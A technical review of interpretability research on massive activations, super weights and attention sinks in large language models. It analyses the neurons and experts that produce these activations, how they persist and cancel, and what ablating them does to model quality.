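Ngnawé and colleagues then took the vector that the feed-forward network reads and removed only its component along the trigger direction. This eliminated the image-token spikes in six of the ten models and cut the share of images with a spike by 45 to 81 per cent in the other four. It barely changed the network's output on ordinary image tokens (the typical cosine between the outputs before and after was 0.999). Removing a random direction instead left the spike rate unchanged.

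This is good causal evidence for the trigger direction, at least for image tokens. The spikes that survived in four models need another explanation. Smaller eigenvalues may contribute to them, or another layer may produce them, since the underlying language models have several layers that can write massive values.

### One large input coordinate

Mao and colleagues start from the one input coordinate that controls the massive activations, and call it the "massive activation gating channel". At the first token of one random sequence in Llama-3.2-1B, coordinate 894 had a value of 8.807, and every other coordinate was below 2 in absolute value. At the four later tokens, coordinate 894 was 0.814, −0.763, 0.335 and 1.029.

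Their theorem describes what any gated feed-forward network does when one input coordinate becomes very large. Write the input as $h=x\,e_i+r$, where $x$ is the value at coordinate $i$, $e_i$ is the unit vector for that coordinate, and $r$ holds all the other entries. Here $h$ already includes the learned scales, so the rows are the stored ones. Neuron $j$'s two readings are

$$g_j\cdot h = g_{ji}\,x+g_j\cdot r,\qquad u_j\cdot h = u_{ji}\,x+u_j\cdot r$$

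As $x$ grows, the terms with $x$ outgrow the others. A gate with positive $g_{ji}$ opens fully, and SiLU of its pre-activation divided by $x$ approaches $g_{ji}$. A gate with negative $g_{ji}$ closes, and the same quantity approaches zero. Dividing the whole output by $x^2$ therefore gives

$$\frac{y}{x^2}\;\to\;\sum_{j:\,g_{ji}>0} g_{ji}\,u_{ji}\,d_j=\sum_j\alpha_j\,\frac{d_j}{\|d_j\|}$$

with $\alpha_j=g_{ji}\,u_{ji}\,\|d_j\|$ for the open neurons and zero for the rest. If $x$ becomes very negative instead, the sum runs over the neurons with negative $g_{ji}$. The theorem in the main text prints a single entry of the down matrix inside the norm, but the proof has the full column, as the algebra requires.

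At coordinate 894, neuron 1417 holds a share $p=0.9998$ of the sum of squared coefficients. The other 8,191 neurons can still tilt the output away from its down column, but the paper bounds the angle $\theta$ between them:

$$|\sin\theta|\le\kappa\sqrt{\frac{1-p}{p}}\approx0.014\,\kappa$$

The factor $\kappa$ compares the length of the other neurons' combined output with the length it would have if their columns were all at right angles. It is above 1 if the neurons' outputs reinforce one another and below 1 if they cancel. The actual sine is 0.0055, which corresponds to an angle of about a third of a degree. In the limit, the network writes only neuron 1417's down column, whose large entries are in the outlier dimensions.

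Mao and colleagues' limit is closely related to the quadratic form $h^\top U_kh$. If the input's only non-zero coordinate is $i$, with value $x$, the form equals $x^2$ times the $i$th diagonal entry of $U_k$. The limit is the same entry with the closed neurons left out. If one direction dominates, the diagonal entry equals $\lambda_k$ times the square of the trigger direction's $i$th entry, so the trigger direction should have a large entry at a controlling coordinate.

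### The swap test and the six models

Mao and colleagues tested whether coordinate 894 matters even when the input is meaningless. They filled the input to the spike layer's feed-forward network with random numbers, drawing the sizes from a Pareto distribution, which produces a few very large values, and choosing the signs at random. The output showed massive activations when they swapped the largest value into coordinate 894, but not when they swapped it into coordinate 0 or 1742.

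Mao and colleagues repeated the test with distributions that produced more extreme values, and the largest output rose from about 40 to about 400. These numbers are hard to compare with the theorem, because the largest of 2,048 draws from the most extreme distribution would typically be in the thousands, and squaring it would give an output far above 400. The researchers presumably rescaled the inputs first. The contrast between coordinates does not depend on rescaling, and it shows that a large value at coordinate 894 can be enough to produce a large output.

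The table below lists the controlling coordinate in each of Mao and colleagues' six models, along with their measurements of SiLU, which compare the gate pre-activations of all neurons in the spike layer before and after the function, for first tokens:

| Model | Layer | Coordinate and sign | Dominant neurons | Cosine before and after SiLU | Length after ÷ before |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 1 | 310, + | 10411, 7890 | 0.972 | 0.810 |
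| Llama-3.2-1B | 1 | 894, + | 1417 | 0.862 | 0.623 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1 | 1395, − | 5601, 3295, 3750 | 0.228 | 0.156 |
| QwQ-32B | 4 | 4626, − | 11696, 1368 | 0.299 | 0.119 |
| Ministral-3-3B | 2 | 2, − | 0, 2 | 0.790 | 0.790 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 1 | 717, + | 2427, 198 | 0.922 | 0.772 |

The sign of the output is arbitrary, because negating a coordinate everywhere the model reads or writes it would flip the sign without changing any prediction.

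### Whether the gates are open

The last two columns are the basis of a dispute over whether SiLU leaves the gate vector of a spike token nearly unchanged. Sun, Canziani and colleagues justified the quadratic form by showing that it does in Llama-2-7B, comparing the vector's direction and length before and after SiLU for tokens from 1,024 sentences. Mao and colleagues applied the same two measures to six models and concluded that this assumption approximately holds only in Llama-2-7B.

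The measures cover every neuron in the layer, however little it writes. Multiplying them makes this clearer. SiLU returns $z\,\sigma(z)$, where $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the fraction of a pre-activation $z$ that passes through the gate. The product of the cosine and the length ratio is

$$\frac{\sum_j z_j^2\,\sigma(z_j)}{\sum_j z_j^2}$$

which is the average fraction that passes, weighted by the squared pre-activations. It comes to about 0.79 for Llama-2-7B, 0.71 for the DeepSeek model, 0.62 for Ministral-3-3B and 0.54 for Llama-3.2-1B, but only 0.04 for the two Qwen models. In the Qwen models, then, most of the gate vector's squared length belongs to neurons with closed gates.

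Those neurons write very little, but they can still dominate the measure. In an invented layer, one outsized neuron has a pre-activation of 50 and 8,000 others each have −1. The cosine between the layer's values before and after SiLU is 0.82 and the length ratio is 0.54, so the layer fails the test, even though SiLU leaves the outsized neuron's value of 50 unchanged to many decimal places.

Mao and colleagues' theorem relies on the same property. In the limit, the neurons that contribute have wide-open gates, for which SiLU is the identity. The theorem sets the closed neurons to zero, whereas $U_k$ includes them as if they were open.

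Their criticism is therefore partly justified. In the Qwen models, the quadratic form describes the whole layer's output poorly. At an outlier dimension, it works only if the neurons with closed gates have small down-projection weights for that dimension or small up-projection outputs. The relevant test would compare SiLU's input and output in the dominant neurons alone, but neither group reports it.

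Other evidence suggests that the dominant gates are open. Li and colleagues found a high positive cosine between the first token and neuron 7890's gate row in Llama-2-7B, though that is the model least in dispute. Ngnawé and colleagues found that the two trigger directions agree closely. This is more useful evidence because five of their six language models belong to the Qwen family, including Qwen2.5-32B, from which Qwen developed QwQ-32B. But they tested the layers that respond to image tokens, which in these Qwen models lie deeper than the layer that responds to the first token. Their result also concerns the best possible input direction, so it is weaker evidence of how accurately the quadratic form predicts the output for real tokens.

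The open-gate approximation probably holds for the neurons that write the massive activations, even where it fails for the layer as a whole.

### What the other coordinates contribute

The claim that a single coordinate controls the massive activations is harder to defend, and the main evidence against it comes from Mao and colleagues' own experiment. They ran ten sentences through Llama-3.2-1B and, just before the spike layer's feed-forward network, replaced the first token's value at coordinate 894 with a chosen number $c$, leaving all other coordinates and tokens unchanged. In the next layer, they measured the sink score, the average share of attention that the first token receives.

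| Value at coordinate 894 | Sink score |
|---|---|
| 8.81 (unmodified average) | 0.89 |
| −2.5 and above | about 0.89 |
| −7.5 and below | about 0.46 |

Later tokens in the example had values between −0.763 and 1.029 at this coordinate. Giving the first token a value in that range leaves its sink score at about 0.89. The sink disappears only when the coordinate is pushed nearly as far below zero as it normally lies above it. (The score cannot fall to zero, because the first token always attends fully to itself. Uniform attention in a ten-token sentence would already give 0.29.)

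The obvious candidate for the missing contribution is the term $g_j\cdot r$, which the theorem drops because it considers the limit of large $x$. But $x = 8.8$ is not large enough to rely on that limit. Neuron 1417's pre-activation is proportional to $x+b$, where $b$ is the combined contribution of all the other coordinates, measured in units of coordinate 894.

If the sink collapses where this neuron's gate closes, at $x=-b$, then $b$ must lie between 2.5 and 7.5. The other coordinates would then supply between 22 and 46 per cent of the pre-activation when $x$ has its normal value of 8.8.

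If the up row is parallel to the gate row, the activation is proportional to $(x+b)^2$, and setting coordinate 894 to zero would leave between 5 and 21 per cent of it. A massive activation of 400 would fall to between about 20 and 85. That could still be enough for a full sink, since Sun, Canziani and colleagues found that further growth adds little to a sink once the massive activations dominate the normalised vector. The sink score is therefore a poor measure of the activation's size. Mao and colleagues show the massive activations only at $c=25$, where they are present, and at $c=-25$, where they are absent. Plotting them for every value of $c$ would test this estimate directly.

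The other coordinates must also help to distinguish the first token from later ones, because the first token still becomes a sink when its value at coordinate 894 is ordinary, while later tokens with similar values normally do not. A useful further test would be to set coordinate 894 to 8.8 at a later token and leave its other coordinates unchanged. The swap test suggests that this might trigger the neuron, but it used random numbers, which are a poor substitute for a real token's vector.

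Several coordinates also seem to be involved in Qwen models. In QwQ-32B, some of the coordinates that differ most between the first and second tokens were outlier dimensions. Mao and colleagues excluded those and chose the first remaining coordinate among the ten with the largest differences. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* reports that in Qwen3-4B, a group of coordinates with large learned scales stands out in the first token's vector, so several coordinates may share the effect.

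Mao and colleagues acknowledge that explaining some models may require more than one coordinate. The trigger direction already accounts for all coordinates, since the dot product $s_\star\cdot h$ adds up their contributions. In Llama-3.2-1B, coordinate 894 appears to contribute the most, but when it is changed to an ordinary value, the other contributions are still large enough to keep the sink in place.

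## What these neurons write and where it goes

When neuron 7890 has a large activation, it adds its down column, multiplied by that activation, to the residual stream. Li and colleagues plotted the column's 4,096 entries and found that most are close to zero and a few are very large. They give coordinate 2533 as an example of a large entry, and Yu and colleagues list the same entry as the super weight of Llama-2-7B.

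### The shape of the down column

Random numbers from a normal distribution, like those that fill the column before training, can stand in for an ordinary column, since Li and colleagues don't show one for comparison. The largest of 4,096 such numbers is typically about 5 times the average size. The tenth largest is about 80 per cent as large as the largest, and the hundredth is about 60 per cent as large.

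The residual stream at a middle layer of Llama-2-7B, by contrast, has a few values far larger than the rest. For one text, Sun, Chen and colleagues report four massive activations, with magnitudes of 2,622, 1,547, 802 and 477. The tenth-largest magnitude is 46, and the hundredth-largest is 10.6, or 0.4 per cent of the largest. The list mixes values from several tokens, but a column with a few large entries would produce this kind of steep drop at the spike tokens.

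Li and colleagues measure the imbalance with the dominance ratio, the largest absolute value in a vector divided by the mean absolute value:

$$\text{DomRatio}(h) = \frac{\max_j |h_j|}{\frac{1}{n}\sum_k |h_k|}$$

The ratio is 1 if all entries have the same size, about 5 for the random column, and 4,096 if only one entry is nonzero. Li and colleagues compute it for the first token's stream vector and find that it rises sharply in the early layers. The average massive activations in Llama-2-7B, 2,557 and −1,507, imply a ratio well over 1,000.

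Neuron 7890 very probably writes to coordinate 1415 as well. The larger of the combined output's values at the two coordinates is 86 per cent of that two-value vector's length, so a neuron whose output column has only one large entry could have a cosine of at most 0.86 with it. Neurons 7890 and 10411 both passed Mao and colleagues' test, which requires a cosine above 0.9, so each must write to both coordinates.

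### Why the value persists

In *Demystifying Singular Defects in Large Language Models*, Wang, Zhang and Salzmann (2025) measured first tokens' vectors before and after the layer 1 feed-forward network in Llama-2-7B. The average length rose from 3.49 to 932. The token's earlier content is still in the residual stream, but its length is less than 0.4 per cent of the new vector's length.

The next 28 layers change the vector only slightly. Sun, Canziani and colleagues found that the contributions of intermediate blocks to the outlier dimensions are typically roughly 100 to 1,000 times smaller than the massive activations. For a value of 2,557, that means each attention or feed-forward block contributes roughly 2.6 to 26. If all 57 blocks between the first write and the cancellation added 26 with the same sign, the value would grow by nearly 1,500. It stays almost constant, so most contributions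 must be near 2.6 or offset one another.

Rounding may also be part of the reason Yu and colleagues saw the massive activation in Llama-7B stay at exactly the same magnitude from layer to layer. In float16, a 16-bit number format that many people use to run these models, neighbouring numbers between 2,048 and 4,096 are 2 apart, so adding less than 1 to a value in that range leaves it unchanged.

The direction is as stable as the size. Wang and colleagues ran 1,000 random passages from WikiText-2 through Llama-2-7B and collected every residual stream vector longer than 500, whatever its layer or position. The average angle between two of them was 3.1 degrees. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* reports similar stability across layers and inputs in Qwen3-4B.

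This persistence depends on the residual stream. *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness* (2026) reports that in networks without one, massive activations still emerge in early layers but mostly fail to reach later ones.

### Cancellation near the output

Near the end of the model, one or a few blocks write values of about the same size and opposite sign into the outlier dimensions. The table converts Sun, Canziani and colleagues' block numbers to layers counted from 0. The writes come from the feed-forward network unless the table lists attention.

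| Model | Number of layers | Layers that create the massive activations | Layers that cancel them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 32 | 1 | 30 |
| Llama-2-13B | 40 | 3 | 38, 39 (attention) |
| Llama-3-8B | 32 | 1 | 31 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 28 | 3, 4 | 26, 27 (attention) |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 48 | 4 | 44, 45, 46, 47 (attention) |
| Qwen3-8B | 36 | 6 | 34, 35 |
| Qwen3-14B | 40 | 6 | 39 (attention) |

The creating layer for Llama-3-8B is the one where Yona and colleagues found neurons 198 and 2427 in the instruction-tuned version.

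The model probably needs the cancellation to make predictions at the spike tokens. A final RMSNorm precedes the matrix that computes the next-token probabilities. If the massive activations were still present at this norm, the model would make nearly the same prediction after every first word.

In Qwen3-14B, attention alone does the cancelling. At the first position, attention applies a fixed linear map to a nearly constant vector, so it can write a constant vector. Later tokens cannot attend heavily to the first token in a head that does this, because they would receive the same large negative values.

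The neurons that cancel massive activations resemble the ones that create them. In Llama-2-7B, layers 1 and 30 both have large norms of $U_k$ at the outlier dimensions and nearly unchanged gate vectors for spike tokens. But spike tokens are easier for the cancelling neurons to detect, because by layer 30 the outlier dimensions dominate the token's normalised vector, and those coordinates alone are enough to identify it.

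Wang and colleagues reached a compatible result by replacing each layer with a linear approximation. They wrote the layer as $x + Rx$, where $x$ is the incoming stream vector and the matrix $R$ stands for everything the layer adds. If the layer removes a massive vector $x$, then

$$x + Rx \approx 0, \qquad\text{so}\qquad Rx \approx -x$$

The massive vector must then be close to an eigenvector of $R$ with an eigenvalue near −1. In layer 30, the researchers found an eigenvector close to the massive vector with a relatively large negative eigenvalue. They infer that this layer can shrink a massive activation but will not create one at an ordinary token.

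This approximation leaves out the division inside RMSNorm. That division obscures the size of the massive activation in the input to layer 30's feed-forward network, even though cancelling a value of 2,622 requires a much larger write than cancelling 802. The size could still be inferred from the small entries of the normalised vector, which are larger when the massive activation is smaller, but neither group tested this.

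Neither group names individual cancelling neurons in Llama-2-7B. Ranking the neurons of layer 30 by their contributions to $U_k$ at coordinates 1415 and 2533 would produce candidates. Yu and colleagues' list of super weights includes only one neuron in the deeper half of any model, neuron 2300 in layer 24 of OLMo-7B. They do not report whether it adds to the massive activation or reduces it.

Late cancellation may not happen in every model. In the pre-norm baseline of *Multi-Gate Residuals* (2026), the largest values keep rising before the output layer. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* reports that large values reappear at the first token in the last two layers of Qwen3-4B, but does not explain why. In Qwen3-8B, the cancellation happens in the last two layers, so the large values in Qwen3-4B may be cancelling writes too.

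### The collapse under RMSNorm

Every attention and feed-forward block between the creation and cancellation of the massive activations applies RMSNorm to the spike token before processing it. Sun, Chen and colleagues report four massive activation magnitudes for two spike tokens in one text. Each spike token has two massive activations, so 2,622 and 1,547 presumably belong to one token and 802 and 477 to the other.

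| | Larger spike token | Smaller spike token |
|---|---|---|
| Massive activations | 2,622 and 1,547 | 802 and 477 |
| Length of the vector | 3,044 | 933 |
| RMSNorm divisor (length ÷ 64) | 47.6 | 14.6 |
| Massive activations after division | 55.1 and 32.5 | 55.0 and 32.7 |
| An entry of 0.2 after division | 0.004 | 0.014 |

The first vector is more than three times as long as the second, but after division their large entries differ by less than 1 per cent, because division removes the difference in length and the ratio between the outlier dimensions is fixed. At an ordinary token, the entries have a root mean square of 1 after division, so 0.004 or 0.014 is very small.

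The small entries still differ between tokens. If the part that varies has a root mean square of 0.5 before division, it forms a vector of length 32. This would tilt the smaller spike token's vector by about 2 degrees and the larger one's by 0.6 degrees, reasonably close to the average angle of 3.1 degrees that Wang and colleagues measured.

The learned scales of RMSNorm then change the proportions. Li and colleagues measured the first token's vector just before attention in layer 2 of Llama-2-7B:

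| Quantity after RMSNorm | Value |
|---|---|
| Absolute value at coordinate 2533 | 1.2568 |
| Mean absolute value | 0.0048 |
| Dominance ratio | 262.88 |

These numbers must include the learned scales. The vector would have a length of 64 without them, but a vector with this maximum and this mean can be no longer than about 5. The scale at coordinate 2533 must be between about 0.02 and 0.04 to bring a value of 33 or 55 down to 1.26. Division alone would have left the dominance ratio well over 1,000, so the scales reduce the imbalance considerably. Sun, Chen and colleagues point to a related case in Llama-2-13B, where earlier research had found an outlier normalisation weight at coordinate 2100, one of that model's two outlier dimensions.

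The other 4,095 coordinates are still significant together, despite the ratio of 263. Their mean absolute value is 0.0048, so they form a vector of length at least 0.31, about a quarter of the value at coordinate 2533. Some of that length, including the part from coordinate 1415, is the same for every spike token. The rest can vary, so "nearly constant" is more accurate than "constant".

### From a constant key to an attention sink

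An attention head computes a query for the current token and a key for each token it can attend to. The score is the dot product of the query and the key, divided by the square root of their length in entries (128 in Llama-2-7B). The key is a linear function of the normalised vector $h$. With $r_i$ as the row of the head's key matrix that multiplies coordinate $i$, and $C$ as the set of outlier dimensions,

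$$k = \sum_i h_i\, r_i \;\approx\; \sum_{i\in C} h_i\, r_i$$

The values $h_i$ at the outlier dimensions are almost the same for every spike token, and the rows $r_i$ are fixed weights, so their keys are almost the same too. Sun, Canziani and colleagues found that the keys of spike tokens typically occupy only one or two dimensions of the head's space.

Li and colleagues simplify further by keeping only coordinate 2533, which makes the key a multiple of one row. Their formula gives the multiple as $\pm\sqrt{n}$, or $\pm 64$, but leaves out the learned scale, so their measured value of 1.2568 is the better figure.

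A constant key creates a sink only if the queries match it. For each head in layer 2, Li and colleagues calculated the direction that the query matrix amplifies most and compared it with the first token's key. In the heads where the two aligned most closely, nearly 100 per cent of the dot products between tokens' queries and that key were positive. The weights of these heads therefore make them favour the first token, whatever the text contains.

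Softmax depends on the differences between scores, so a positive score alone may not be enough. If the first token competes with 1,000 others that all have the same score, it gets 52 per cent of the attention when its score is 7 higher than theirs and 89 per cent when it is 9 higher. In Llama-2-7B, Sun, Chen and colleagues found that the average scores for spike tokens were slightly positive from layer 2 onwards, while many of the others were negative.

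Sun, Canziani and colleagues compared a head that had a sink with one that did not. In the head with a sink, the queries of ordinary tokens lay closer to the spike tokens' key than to the keys of ordinary tokens. In the head without one, they were about equally far from both kinds of key. The comparison used t-SNE, which plots high-dimensional vectors on a plane. This method preserves which vectors are neighbours but distorts larger distances, so the plots illustrate the explanation but test it only weakly. The description also omits rotary position encoding, which rotates queries and keys according to their positions. For a sink to persist over long distances, the query and key must still match after this rotation.

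The timing fits this account in Llama-2-7B. Li and colleagues found little attention to the first token in layers 0 and 1 and a sudden increase around layer 2, the first layer to read the massive activations. Sun, Chen and colleagues saw attention concentrate on both spike tokens in their example text, not only the first token. Qwen3-4B fits less well. According to *A Single Layer to Explain Them All*, a sink is already visible in the attention part of the spike layer, which runs before that layer's feed-forward network writes anything. The paper attributes this early sink to a stable direction that the first token's vector already has.

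Attention sinks can also form without massive activations. Sun, Canziani and colleagues trained a model with a different normalisation, and its activations peaked at 153, compared with 3,818 in the standard model. Even so, 61 per cent of its heads had a sink, compared with 46 per cent in the standard model.

A head that attends to a spike token also copies its value vector. Value vectors are linear functions of the same normalised input as keys, so they are nearly constant too. Sun, Chen and colleagues split the attention output for "Summer is warm. Winter is cold." into two parts, one from "Summer" and the first full stop, and one from all other tokens. The first part was nearly identical at every position and looked much the same for other texts. Later tokens receive almost the same vector through these heads whatever the first word was.

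## What happens when they are removed

In many models, removing the weights that produce a vector that hardly varies from one text to another leaves the model unable to write a sentence, even though the vector carries almost no information about the text. Researchers have tried removing single entries of a down column, whole neurons and whole experts.

Li and colleagues measured neuron 7890 but did not remove it. Their interventions changed the attention mask and the attention output, so the causal evidence about that neuron has to come from other groups.

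### One entry of the down matrix

Yu and colleagues set the super weight of Llama-7B, entry [3968, 7003], to zero. As a control, they kept that entry and zeroed the 7,000 largest other weights, some of them larger than the super weight.

| Llama-7B | Mean accuracy, seven tasks | LAMBADA accuracy | Perplexity, WikiText-2 | Perplexity, C4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 70.11 | 73.51 | 5.67 | 7.08 |
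| Super weight zeroed | 35.14 | 0.52 | 1,211 | 764 |
| 7,000 other large weights zeroed | 69.22 | 69.88 | 6.08 | 7.57 |
| Super weight zeroed, massive activation restored | 50.09 | 12.79 | 721 | 476 |

Six of the seven tasks are multiple choice, and the seventh, LAMBADA, requires predicting the last word of a passage. Guessing would score about 29 on average, so the damaged model does only slightly better than chance. Its perplexity of 1,211 is bad, but a model that gave all 32,000 tokens in the vocabulary the same probability would have a perplexity of 32,000. This suggests that the damaged model still assigns higher probability to common words.

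Across 500 LAMBADA prompts, removing the super weight roughly doubled the probability of "the" and raised the probability of the full stop about 5 times and the comma about 10 times. After "Summer is hot. Winter is", the intact model gave "cold" a probability of 81.4 per cent, while the model without the super weight ranked "the" first, at 9.0 per cent.

Yu and colleagues conclude that the super weight suppresses stopwords, the very common words that carry little meaning. A simpler reading is that the model can no longer use the context without this weight, so it predicts the most frequent tokens, which are stopwords. The control can't distinguish between these explanations, because zeroing the 7,000 other weights did too little harm. That would require a comparison with a model damaged just as severely in some other way.

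Researchers also multiplied the super weight by factors of up to 3, and some factors above 1 improved accuracy a little. In Llama-7B, the score on Winogrande, a test of pronoun resolution, rose from 70.01 to 71.11, but the score on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most likely continuation of a passage, slipped from 56.93 to 56.76. The massive activation therefore has to be large, but its exact size matters little. RMSNorm would explain this, since once the activation dominates the vector, increasing it further hardly changes the normalised result.

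### The loss that the massive activation does not explain

Yu and colleagues removed the super weight but restored the massive activation by hand at the layer where it first appears (last row of the table). They report that this recovered about 42 per cent of the lost accuracy. They infer that the super weight also acts through other tokens, since it writes to coordinate 3968 at every position.

The 42 per cent recovery figure is probably too high. The restored model's scores on HellaSwag and Winogrande, 56.93 and 70.01, are identical to the original model's. A copying error seems more likely than an exact match on both tasks from a model with a perplexity of 721. On the other five tasks, average accuracy fell from 72.8 to 31.8 and then rose to 44.7, recovering 31 per cent of the loss. Measured by the logarithm of perplexity, the recovery is only about 10 per cent on either text collection.

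So most of the damage remains unexplained, and an experiment by Yona and colleagues makes the explanation through other tokens harder to accept. They wrote a patch to stop repeated tokens from triggering the outsized neuron. It leaves the first token alone, and at every later token it replaces the neuron's up reading with the one from the second token, which is normally small. They tested the patched models on five benchmarks:

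| Benchmark | Llama-7B, before and after | Llama-2-7B, before and after | Mistral-7B-Instruct, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 29.81, 29.93 | 41.20, 42.17 | 53.41, 52.58 |
| HellaSwag | 56.97, 56.95 | 57.12, 57.13 | 56.23, 55.75 |
| TruthfulQA | 31.21, 29.38 | 34.15, 34.39 | 53.37, 52.26 |
| Winogrande | 69.93, 69.93 | 68.98, 69.06 | 69.30, 68.82 |
| AI2-ARC | 41.89, 42.15 | 43.52, 43.34 | 50.17, 49.66 |

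In Llama-7B, the patch presumably acts on neuron 7003, the one with the super weight. Holding that neuron's up-projection output constant at later tokens barely hurt performance, which suggests that the neuron matters little there.

The two results are compatible if the neuron adds a small, nearly constant amount at ordinary tokens, which the patch keeps and zeroing removes. Alternatively, zeroing one entry may do harm that the patch avoids. Wherever the neuron fires, its other large entries still reach the stream, so the token's vector resembles neither a normal spike token's nor an ordinary token's. Zeroing the entry only at the first token, and then only at later tokens, would show where the loss arises.

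### Neuron 7890 itself

Yona and colleagues ablated neuron 7890 in Llama-2-7B, which shrank the model's large vectors. They measured only the length of those vectors, so the experiment gives no evidence about the quality of the model's text.

The patch adds something about function. In Llama-2-7B, the first full stop or line break normally becomes a spike token too, and holding down neuron 7890's up reading should remove much of its output there. Since the benchmarks hardly moved, the model can apparently manage without most of that second spike, provided the first token keeps its own. (Neuron 10411, which the published patch leaves untouched, may still write some of it.)

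In the examples Yona and colleagues printed, the patch worked as intended. An unpatched Llama-7B that was repeating "poem" drifted to "poetry" and "rhymes" in one run and to a passage about the nineteenth-century United States in another. The patched model kept repeating its word, "company". Yona and colleagues did not measure how often the patch succeeds.

*Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models* (Su, Li and colleagues, 2025) tests the weights more directly in LLaVA-1.5-7B, a vision-language model whose language part derives from Llama-2-7B. Its outsized neuron is still number 7890. Su and colleagues located two super weights in the neuron's down column, at coordinates 1415 and 2533, so the neuron writes to both outlier dimensions. When asked about a baseball player in a photograph, the intact model answered that he wore the number 44. With the two entries set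 to zero, it repeatedly printed the fragments "Op" and "quin". Removing random weights left the answer unchanged. The change in output is obvious, but the evidence consists of only two such image questions, without scores.

### A few neurons against all the others

Oh, Shin and Oh compared two ablations in the spike layer. In one, they silenced the five most active neurons by setting their gate and up rows to zero. In the other, they silenced every neuron except those five.

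| Model | Accuracy: original | Five silenced | Only five kept | Perplexity: original | Five silenced | Only five kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 73.0 | 39.4 | 71.0 | 8.22 | 123 | 20.95 |
| Llama-3-70B | 80.1 | 38.9 | 59.4 | 5.43 | 7,707 | 6.89 |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 81.3 | 38.1 | 76.4 | 3.61 | 1,135 | 5.81 |

The accuracies are averages over five tasks, and the perplexities are averages over three text collections. In Llama-3-8B, silencing more than 14,000 neurons lowered accuracy by 2 points, while silencing five lowered it by nearly 34. With its top five neurons silenced, the instruction-tuned version just repeated the user's prompt.

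Oh, Shin and Oh also varied how many neurons they kept or silenced. In the Llama models with up to 13 billion parameters, keeping a single neuron in the layer almost preserved the original accuracy. In Llama-2-7B that neuron is 7890, which is therefore nearly sufficient on its own. It is less clear whether silencing it alone would be enough to reduce accuracy, because the paper reports a noticeable drop in all the Llama models once three neurons were silenced, and in Llama-2-7B those three include 10411.

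The experiment doesn't support their conclusion that pre-training concentrates its learning on these few weights. Many other layers also add to the residual stream, so a model can often tolerate losing one layer's ordinary neurons, whatever those neurons have learned. Losing the massive activation does more damage because few or no other layers supply it. The ordinary neurons also contribute to the 70B model's performance. It lost more than 20 points of accuracy with only five neurons left in the layer, and needed about 30 neurons to keep its performance.

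### Three experts out of 6,144

Su and colleagues searched mixture-of-experts models for experts whose largest output exceeded both the 99.5th percentile of all experts and a tenth of the overall maximum, in the layers where massive activations form. Qwen3-30B-A3B has three of these "super experts" among its 6,144 experts, one each in layers 1, 2 and 3. Their largest outputs were 744, 540 and 430, while the next largest was 63.5. The router, the small network that assigns tokens to experts, gives them exceptionally high scores for the first token.

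Su and colleagues then had the model skip these experts whenever the router selected them.

| Model | Experts skipped | Accuracy: before | Accuracy: after | Perplexity: before | Perplexity: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 3 of 6,144 | 70.22 | 55.00 | 8.70 | 59.86 |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 2 of 1,782 | 60.27 | 43.90 | 6.31 | 10.75 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 1 of 256 | 67.84 | 49.38 | 3.84 | 6.23 |
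| Qwen3-30B-A3B, reasoning mode | 3 of 6,144 | 69.37 | 4.02 | 8.70 | 59.86 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 10 of 15,677 | 75.64 | 1.81 | 3.33 | 5.18 |

The first three rows are averages over nine ordinary tasks. The last two are averages over harder tests in mathematics, science and programming, which the model answers by writing out its reasoning. Skipping the same number of randomly chosen experts, even from the same layers, changed average accuracy by at most 0.4 points.

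DeepSeek-R1 is unusual. After the removal its perplexity was still fairly low, at 5.18, but its score on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, fell from 97.6 to 4.0 per cent. A perplexity test gives the model real text at every step, so its own mistakes never enter its input. When the model writes a long solution, its input includes what it has already written, and Su and colleagues found that nearly every solution became repetitive and continued that way until it reached the length limit. The ablations measured only by perplexity or multiple-choice scores may therefore understate the damage to free-form generation.

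The removal also reduced attention to the first token in Qwen3-30B-A3B by around 90 per cent across layers. In a second control, skipping three experts in the last layer that also produce very large outputs raised perplexity only from 8.70 to 8.71.

Skipping a whole expert removes all its weights at once, so Su and colleagues looked inside the three experts. Each contains a single super weight, at neurons 711, 59 and 423, and all three write to coordinate 940 of the residual stream. Zeroing only these three weights made the model loop. When asked to solve $3x+7=25$, it began sensibly but then kept writing "Wait, no, that's not".

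Their explanation for the repetition is that super experts help the model detect where a text ends. They trained a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits activations into more interpretable features, on the output of layer 1 in Llama-3.2-1B. The features most closely tied to the super-weight neuron responded strongly to the end-of-text token. But outsized neurons respond to a handful of special tokens anyway, so these features may only show what triggers the neuron. The loss of the attention sink would explain the repetition equally well, without requiring the neuron to detect the end of a text.

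### Which models resist

Subramanian and colleagues repeated the single-weight ablation in July 2026. With coordinates from Yu and colleagues, all five models they tested collapsed:

| Model | Entries zeroed | Perplexity: before | Perplexity: after | ARC-Easy: before | ARC-Easy: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | 2 | 13.09 | 47,951 | 60.6 | 27.0 |
| OLMo-7B | 2 | 9.59 | 42,024 | 73.3 | 60.5 |
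| Phi-3-mini | 6 | 9.48 | 3,543 | 81.9 | 34.3 |
| Mistral-7B-v0.1 | 1 | 8.08 | infinite | 80.3 | 25.6 |
| Llama-3-8B | 3 | 7.44 | infinite | 80.8 | 25.1 |

OLMo-7B kept most of its score on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions with about four options each, although its perplexity became enormous. The model answers such a question correctly if it gives the right option a higher probability than the wrong ones, even if all the probabilities are low.

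According to one paper's abstract, removing these weights does not damage all models. But the evidence comes from five models in which the researchers zeroed the two largest weights instead of the ones that produce activation spikes. When other groups chose which weights to remove more accurately, in the same models or close relatives, most of the apparent resistance disappeared.

Owen, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025), in *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs*, zeroed the massive activations themselves at the layer where they first appear. The perplexities below come from different test set-ups, so only the change within each cell matters.

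| Model | Two largest weights zeroed (Subramanian and colleagues) | A better-aimed ablation |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 11.96 to 11.96 | massive activations zeroed: 9.07 to 6,249 (Owen and colleagues); four entries of neuron 1417 zeroed: repetitive text (Su and colleagues) |
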